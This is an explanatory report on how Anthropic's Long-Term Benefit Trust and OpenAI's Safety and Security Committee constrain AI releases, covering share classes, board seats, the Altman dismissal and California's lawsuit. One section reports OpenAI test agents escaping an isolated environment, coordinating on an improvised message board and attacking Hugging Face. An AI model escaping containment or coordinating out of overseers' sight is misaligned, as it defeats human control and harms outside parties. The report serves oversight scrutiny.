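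The trustees can't tell a director how to vote. A director who followed their orders without thinking the matter through would risk breaching her duties to the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may put public safety ahead of some profit, but they may also look at the same evidence as the trustees and decide to go ahead with a release. The directors remain responsible for the decision either way.

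The trust's right to appoint directors is legally binding. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trust had elected, the trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to rule on who validly holds the seat, under section 225 of the state's corporation law. Directors may follow the trustees' opinions about products out of respect or to keep their seats, but the trust can't enforce those opinions in the same way, so they are at most practically binding.

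### The 2023 design

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect directors. The company and its legal advisers then revised the plan and looked for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic published an outline of the result in 2023.

The company's reasoning started from *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but a person who might die in an AI-assisted attack has no contract to bargain over. Unlike a shareholder, that person also can't vote directors out or sue them, even at a PBC. Anthropic created the trust to put some of the pressure on directors that such people can't.

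The trust's power comes from *Class T stock*, a class of shares that only the trust holds. According to the designers' legal account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), these shares let the trustees elect directors. Anthropic planned to increase the number of directors they elect as the company passed certain dates and funding milestones, and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It also gave its newer investors a director of their own.

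The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances shareholders' financial interests with that purpose and with the interests of people its conduct affects. Trustees therefore can't ignore profit, even when safety is at stake.

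Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the company has no formal vote on new trustees under the published design. The short terms give the trustees a regular chance to replace a colleague.

Class T stock also entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The LessWrong user loops, who had read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, gave two examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026): the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them, but it doesn't stop either transfer.

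Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The trust would deal mainly with extreme, long-range risks, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic dangers rather than race to be first to market.

### How the trust gained and lost its majority

Anthropic originally planned for a first outside appointment in 2023, but the trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, came next. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave trust-elected directors four of the seven board seats, within the four years Anthropic had promised.

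That majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and loops assumes he had a conflict of interest. By late October the trust still had not filled his seat.

The trustees changed even more than the directors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but the October list no longer included him. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic (2026)). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, was the fourth member, and one seat was empty. One former trustee has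 joined Anthropic's staff.

In September, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it asked shareholders to give its seven co-founders a special class of stock with control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company published its preliminary prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

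### Seven seats and six directors

The latest available lists, from October 2026, show six directors. The lists appear in loops, a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

| Director | Position | Who elected this seat before the listing | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders | Shareholders in a general vote |
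| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common shareholders | Shareholders in a general vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders (investors) | Shareholders in a general vote |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | The trust |
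| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | Held by Jay Kreps until May 2026 | The trust | The trust |

In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the *authorized* members of the board. This preserves the trust's majority if the board grows, since a nine-member board would need five trust directors. It doesn't guarantee a majority of the sitting directors, because an authorized seat can be empty. With Kreps gone, the trust has elected three of the six sitting directors.

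Under Delaware's default rule, a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, so a tie defeats it. A certificate can change this by giving one director extra voting power. According to loops, the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Anthropic had to amend the certificate again at the listing to create new classes of shares, so the tie-break may no longer apply.

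The effect of a vacancy depends on how ties are broken and which side needs a majority. In the table below, the trust's directors oppose a release and the other three favour it.

| Board | The executives ask the board to approve the release | The trust's directors move to halt a release already under way |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | Fails, 3–4 | Passes, 4–3 |
| One trust seat vacant, and a tie defeats a motion | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–3 |
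| One trust seat vacant, and the chief executive breaks ties | Passes | Fails |

Companies often launch products without a board vote, so the last column probably matters more. With six directors, the trust's three can't halt anything or replace the chief executive unless one of the others joins them. In a vote to replace him, the chief executive's conflict of interest would presumably stop him from breaking a 3–3 tie, but a tied vote would fail anyway.

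Even with every seat filled, the trust's side loses the vote if one of its four directors defects. If each of the four agrees with the trustees on 90% of difficult questions, independently of the others, all four will agree with the trustees only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The trustees would need either very reliable directors or the occasional support of someone like Razavi.

### The shares after the listing

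The preliminary prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Companies file a Form S-1 with the US securities regulator before they sell shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
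| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth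 of Anthropic but hold just over half of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could do so without losing control of Class F.

The founders vote the share as a group. If a majority of them can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should become much more powerful relative to everyone else as the founders leave.

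Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, meaning something like serious misconduct, unless the company's certificate of incorporation allows removal without cause. If Anthropic's doesn't, the trust couldn't replace a director whose judgment it no longer trusted until that director's term ended.

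### The seat that employees can contest

The trust has less freedom over one of its four seats than over the other three. According to 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch's report, one trust-elected director is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The employees probably vote through Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

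This matters a great deal in board votes, because the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors. If all seats were full and the trust wanted the board to halt a release, those three could vote to halt it and still lose 3–4 if the designated director sided with the founders' three. The trust could then try to replace the designated director, but if the nominating committee objected and the employees voted to keep the director, the release would go ahead.

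In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. However, the founders don't control the process by themselves. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, but she would presumably need other members to agree with her before the committee could object, and then the employees would have to take her side.

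The trust's power to elect most of the board allowed Anthropic to put its president on the committee that can challenge the trust's choices. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and it used the exemption to give her the seat.

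Employees may not always side with the founders. They know more about Anthropic's models than the trustees do, and some joined the company because they worry about AI. But many also own shares, and a vote to support the trust could cost them a lot of money.

### Can the trust block a decision?

Accounts of the trust's powers seem to conflict. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust could block important decisions. A German version appeared as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But the newsletter Popular AI reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that the filing states that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy.

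Whether the trust can block a company decision depends on what counts as a decision and as blocking it. According to the cover of the prospectus, Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove its directors, but no other vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The board and the executives decide on releases, prices and research plans. The trust can block such a decision only indirectly, if its directors have the votes and agree with the trustees.

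The trust has a more direct veto over changes to its own stock. Under the September 2026 certificate, nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. As the only Class T holder, the trust can also refuse an amendment that would remove the class's special rights, so a sale or restructuring that depended on such an amendment would need its approval. The Journal may have meant this kind of decision, or a consent right in one of the trust's unpublished agreements.

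The filing is better evidence than a newspaper's summary because investors can sue Anthropic over false statements in it. Its description also fits the 2023 outline, under which the trust would get notice of major changes and the board was expected to make the important decisions. The trust therefore appears to have no veto over releases. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* likewise identified the election of directors as the trust's one major formal power.

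The trustees also advise Anthropic as part of its safety procedures. Anthropic has consulted them on changes to its safety policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. These reports could give the trustees early warning, but Anthropic doesn't have to follow their advice.

### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and wanted a way to fix it in case its design proved bad. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also added "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained seats. Anthropic didn't give the percentages in its announcement.

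| Change | Who has to agree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds three of the trust's seats | The trustees | The 2026 prospectus and 凤凰网 |
| Who holds the designated seat, unless there is misconduct | The trustees, and then the nominating committee or the employees | 凤凰网 |
| Conversion of the Class T share into an ordinary one | The trust, and supermajorities of several other classes | loops, on the September 2026 certificate |
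| Most changes to the trust | The trustees, with either the board or the other shareholders | Anthropic's 2023 outline |
| Changes under the failsafe | A large supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees | Anthropic's 2023 outline |

loops found nothing in the September certificate that would let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October, as was a *voting agreement* that the trust had apparently signed. The voting agreement could in principle limit whom the trust may appoint.

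The founders' new voting share also affects the failsafe, if the failsafe survived the listing. If it requires 75% of the general vote, outside investors could never use it without the founders, because the public's Class A shares hold only 49.9%. The founders, who start with 50.1%, would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the public's votes. But if the failsafe counts shares by number, the founders hold only a tenth and couldn't stop the other 90%, so large investors would have much more influence.

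An ordinary amendment to the certificate is harder to pass without the trust, because the directors have to propose it and the trust elects a majority of the authorized seats. The founders control the general vote, but they can't remove Class T's rights without the trust's consent. Apart from the failsafe, the founders and the trust need each other's cooperation to change the rules.

Anthropic has also planned for Class T ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because the people the purpose is meant to protect can't sue to enforce it.

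Put to the five questions, the trust does better than an advisory council on enforcement and worse on speed and scope.

| Question | The LTBT's appointment right |
|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | Who fills four of the seven board seats, but no product or release directly |
| What sets it off? | The trustees' own judgment, with the help of advance notice of some actions |
| What follows if the company disregards the body? | It can't lawfully seat its own choice instead. If it ignores advice, the trustees can replace directors |
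| Who can enforce that consequence? | The trust, as a shareholder, in Delaware's courts |
| Who can repeal it? | The trust together with the board and shareholders, or a supermajority under the failsafe |

### The case against the trust, and the designers' answer

The best-known criticism came after Kreps joined the board, when the trust was still far from appointing a majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. If shareholders could overrule or abolish the trust, and nobody outside the company knew how many votes that took, outsiders had no good reason to rely on it.

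According to the post, the trust could fail even if no one had bad intentions. Trustees must be able to act against people with an enormous amount of money at stake, and that is hard to arrange even for lawyers who sincerely want to. A few badly chosen clauses could leave the trust powerless in practice.

The prospectus addressed part of the complaint about secrecy by confirming that the trust elects a board majority and describing the founders' and employees' powers. But Anthropic had asked the public to take the trust seriously for three years before publishing this, and the agreements that would settle the question about the failsafe were private throughout.

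Anthropic defends the failsafe on the grounds that people rarely design a new institution correctly on the first attempt. Without it, the other shareholders could do little if the trustees began to block every release for trivial reasons, or if three of them tried to use the company for their own political ends. A rising threshold also makes sense if the design becomes better tested and the stakes grow as the company does.

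Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI and judged Anthropic's structure better because of the failsafe, which lets a supermajority of investors terminate the arrangement. One argument for this view is that investors who have no formal way to override a board will look for an informal one, and a formal override with a high threshold might be more predictable. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the directors who had voted him out then left.

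This defence depends heavily on the threshold. A 90% requirement would protect investors from rogue trustees and still let the trust survive most arguments about profit, but a 60% requirement could let investors remove the trust in the kind of dispute it exists for.

Critics also object to the people the trust has chosen. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan built their careers in streaming, corporate finance and pharmaceuticals. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 is known mainly for AI safety research.

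General experience may be more useful than this criticism suggests. Directors spend much of their time judging executives, and someone who has run a large company may notice sooner when a chief executive is avoiding a question. The head of a drug company also has experience with products that must pass safety trials before sale. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee and can hire technical advisers. The criticism is more persuasive about hard cases, where Anthropic's own researchers disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A director without technical knowledge may then defer to the chief executive, who is usually the best informed.

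The designers' main answer to all this is the trustees' power to remove directors. A director who knows the trustees can replace her has a reason to listen to them, so the trust might influence the board for years without dismissing anyone. The threat of removal has a clear advantage over an adviser's threat to resign, because trustees who remove a director keep their positions and can do it again.

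But the threat of removal may not frighten directors much. Hastings, for example, is a billionaire and doesn't need the job. Removal works mainly by changing the votes on the board. To do that, the trust needs a replacement ready, and any challenge from the nominating committee has to fail. Keeping a list of people who have agreed to serve would make the threat more credible and take little effort. The trust's long delay in filling Kreps's seat suggests it didn't have such a list or was in no hurry to use it.

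### What would count as a test

The trust's power would only be properly tested if the trustees wanted something that the founders strongly opposed and that would cost the company a lot. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to fall behind its rivals if it fails. That test could come if the trustees decided that this work had become too dangerous and wanted to halt it for six months.

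The trustees would face enormous pressure. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, a 5% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $75 billion. New investors would share the loss, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees would have to convince four directors, or replace the ones who disagreed, and perhaps win a vote among employees whose own shares were falling. If the board still ordered the halt and the executives obeyed, that would show that the appointment right works. But outsiders might never learn of the attempt if the trustees backed down after a phone call from the founders.

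No conflict of this kind has become public. The trust gained its majority in April 2026 without a visible dispute, and it is not known to have removed a director. The founders' share was perhaps the closest thing to a test. It gave a majority of the general vote to the seven founders, whom the trust may one day have to restrain. Delaware law required the board to approve the change, and the trust had elected half of the sitting directors at the time. The trustees may have welcomed the change because the founders' votes also protect Anthropic from investors who care only about profit, or they may have objected in private and lost.

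The new structure is probably strongest against outside investors, because the founders and the trust can resist them together. It is weaker if the founders become reckless, because the trust would then be the main check on them and could freely choose only three directors.

The listing should at least make a future conflict easier to see. A listed company in the United States must report within four business days when a director leaves or joins its board. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, it must describe the disagreement in the report.

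## OpenAI's safety committee: the power to stop a release

A *stopping power* is a right to prevent a company from doing something specific, such as releasing a product. It can be an *approval right*, which requires the company to get permission first, or a *halt right*, which lets the company go ahead unless it is told to stop. The difference matters when the people who hold the power are too busy or too badly informed to act, because the company can then release the product under a halt right but not under an approval right.

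OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can directly halt a model's release. The company's Expert Council only advises, and Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors.

The SSC is a borderline case of an outside body. Its members aren't OpenAI employees, but they are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and most have also been directors of the business whose models they review. Because its members are directors, the SSC could hold the powers of a Delaware board committee, which a council of outside advisers could not have held. But most of the people who can stop a release therefore also share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

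### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business outright, and investors had no vote on its board. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he quit the same day.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

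The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the dismissal took effect at once without a court having to rule on it. But OpenAI couldn't run without its researchers, who were about to leave, or its computing power, which came from Microsoft. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in control of a company with almost no staff. Altman's departure also put in doubt a planned sale that would have let employees sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

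The board's firing of Altman is a poor test of whether safety oversight can survive commercial pressure, though people often cite it as proof that it can't. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the board fired him over safety concerns, and that Sutskever had spent a year documenting what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. Neither account is neutral, since one comes from a plaintiff and OpenAI's new board oversaw the other. In any case, the directors never gave employees a specific danger to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, so we don't know how the staff would have responded to one.

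Dismissing a popular chief executive is also much more drastic than postponing a model. Employees who would resign over Altman might accept a six-week delay, especially if they had seen worrying test results themselves. The dismissal shows that a legally valid decision can be reversed within days if the people who run the company refuse to accept it, but not that they would resist every smaller use of power in the same way.

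### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation started with a stake of about 26% in the business, and that stake was worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details most of them.

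The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also the power to remove them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, explains that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director. If votes match ownership and the Foundation holds 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal. The other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors can therefore remove a director whose decisions cost them money, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

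The SSC belongs to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders know that the committee can stop a release, but they can't check whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or who decides what counts as a safety question.

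On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a release by three months would cost the company $2 billion, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the loss.

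This rule protects a cautious director from the complaint that she wasted shareholders' money. It does less to restrain a reckless director, who could argue that a fast release serves humanity because the model will speed up medical research, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. It would be hard to prove in court that the reckless director's real motive was profit.

The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and board committees. He also receives the information that its directors regularly get and any other safety information they receive. This lets Kolter hear about plans early, but he has no vote at those meetings and can miss a problem that executives haven't reported to the directors.

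The answers to the five questions are stronger than for most advisory bodies, though several depend on documents that OpenAI has kept private.

| Question | The SSC's stopping power |
|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | Releases of models and AI systems, and other company actions "relating to safety and security" |
| What sets it off? | The committee's own judgment, even if a model meets OpenAI's thresholds |
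| What follows if the company disregards the body? | Probably a breach of the company's contract with the Foundation, which can also replace the company's directors |
| Who can enforce that consequence? | The Foundation, with the attorneys general as a backstop |
| Who can repeal it? | The Foundation's board, but removing the power to halt releases would break the memorandum unless California agreed |

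### What California and Delaware added

Without the attorneys general, the arrangement would depend on the Foundation's directors being willing to enforce it against a company that nearly all of them also direct.

California's memorandum is an agreement between the attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the nonprofit. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta signed for the people of California, so he shouldn't have the trouble enforcing it that an unpaid adviser would have, since she loses nothing when a company ignores her. The memorandum doesn't specify a penalty, so a judge would have to choose the remedy, which might simply be an order to comply.

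Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out similar conditions in a Statement of No Objection. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors breach their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. This authority may be more useful than the specific terms of the agreements, because a committee can have every power it was promised and still fail to use it. But the attorneys general would need evidence of why the committee acted as it did.

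To help California watch over the arrangement, OpenAI accepted several duties with deadlines.

| What OpenAI must do under the California memorandum | When |
|---|---|
| Give notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a cut to the rights of Class N shares or a headquarters move out of California | At least 21 days ahead |
| Give notice of any material change to the SSC's authority | In advance, with no set period |
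| Make senior company staff available to the attorney general | Every quarter, or more often if needed |
| Make members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available | Twice a year |
| Publish a report on the company's progress toward its mission | At least once a year |
| Have another director, besides the SSC's chair, who serves only on the Foundation's board | Within one year |

The notice periods give California's attorney general time to negotiate or go to court over a proposed change, but not a veto. He can also hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

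The deadline for another Foundation-only director was 28 October 2026. In early September, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. OpenAI had appointed two new directors in July, but each joined both boards.

On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) does not mention a seat on the company's board. If he doesn't have one, he and Kolter are the two Foundation-only directors that Delaware required.

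California's stricter wording requires at least one "current" director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" means someone who was already a director when the two sides signed the memorandum in October 2025, and Christiano was not. On that reading, one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. The attorney general could reasonably accept Christiano instead, since he would serve the clause's apparent purpose just as well. OpenAI seems to have met Delaware's version of the deadline, but it's unclear whether it met California's, and there is no known public confirmation of either.

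### Has the committee stopped anything?

The SSC has delayed models at least twice. Kolter disclosed this in May 2026 when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. The coalition quotes the transcript in its second review, Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that the committee's questions and requests for data had held up a model on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

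There is a public record of the committee using its power to delay releases, but it is very limited. The coalition notes that the public lacks details about when and why the committee acted. Some of the delays may predate the 2025 agreements, since the committee has existed since 2024. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a model.

Kolter testified under oath, so his account that the delays happened is fairly reliable. It's harder to know how much they hurt OpenAI. Executives had little reason to object if the committee held a model for a few days while engineers finished a report. Their acceptance would be stronger evidence of the committee's power if it held back a major model for two months while a rival took customers.

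### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in cybersecurity tests escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the warning signs from OpenAI's reports and the press:

- **12 May:** Agents that were meant to be working separately began to communicate on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but didn't understand its significance.
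- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after patching the server.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The SSC's right to halt releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", so it could presumably have demanded that the tests stop. But someone would first have had to tell it about the message board or the crashed server. The coalition could not establish whether anyone did, or whether the committee was involved in the decision to continue.

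After the break-in, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, because the model might have reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra's, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

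The committee therefore presumably allowed Astra's release, perhaps after asking for changes. It may also have pushed for the August pause, but the executives could just as easily have decided on it themselves. OpenAI's public account of the pause refers to decisions by the company.

Christiano's appointment is the most visible change to the committee since the break-in. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Given these views, he seems more likely than most directors to vote for a halt, but he has only one vote.

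The coalition's September review, which it finished before Christiano joined, went through 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general.

| The coalition's assessment | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 |

The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony. It rated the committee's contractual approval right only "presumed compliant" because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract. The three potential failures concerned the independence of the company's directors, the resources the company gives the Foundation, and the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission.

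These findings don't prove that OpenAI broke its commitments. On the mission-only rule, for example, the coalition inferred from the July incident that the company might not have put safety first. That suspicion is reasonable, but an engineer who misjudged a warning sign may not have been thinking about profit. The review's clearest finding is how little outsiders can check. For 8 of the 20 commitments, the coalition could only presume compliance.

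### California's lawsuit

When OpenAI restructured, Bonta said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). On 16 November 2026, just over a year later, he sued the Foundation and the company.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company spokesperson told the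 Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. He could win on either ground without showing that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs mention neither the memorandum nor the SSC. He could still use the memorandum as evidence, for instance to show what OpenAI had told the state about its safety oversight.

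Bonta doesn't explain this choice in the complaint's introduction, but the memorandum's wording suggests a reason. Many of its terms guarantee that certain people have certain powers, so if the SSC had the authority to stop the tests and didn't use it, OpenAI may not have broken that term. The mission-only rule is more promising for the state, but Bonta would have to prove what the directors were thinking about. He can instead argue under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

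Under that law, Bonta is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, the profits that came from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each of a million users who received misleading statements, they could in theory reach $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a $400,000 penalty, and perhaps more than a $5 billion one.

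The complaint also casts some doubt on the value of the state's right to regular meetings. The memorandum says OpenAI will provide "timely information about its operations", but Bonta still had to issue a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a promise of meetings is a weak substitute for a right to see particular documents.

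In May, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, urged him to reopen the 2025 deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial. The lawsuit instead challenges OpenAI's conduct, and the remedies reported so far would leave the Foundation and the SSC in place.

### Does a veto work if nobody uses it?

Critics doubt that the SSC would stop a release that the company badly wanted. Until Christiano joined, every member except Kolter was also a director of the company. The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors has the same weakness, because nearly everyone voting on a removal would be judging themselves or their colleagues.

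Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly, and the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. But it's hard for a director who has approved a sales plan on one board to ignore sales when judging the model behind it on the other.

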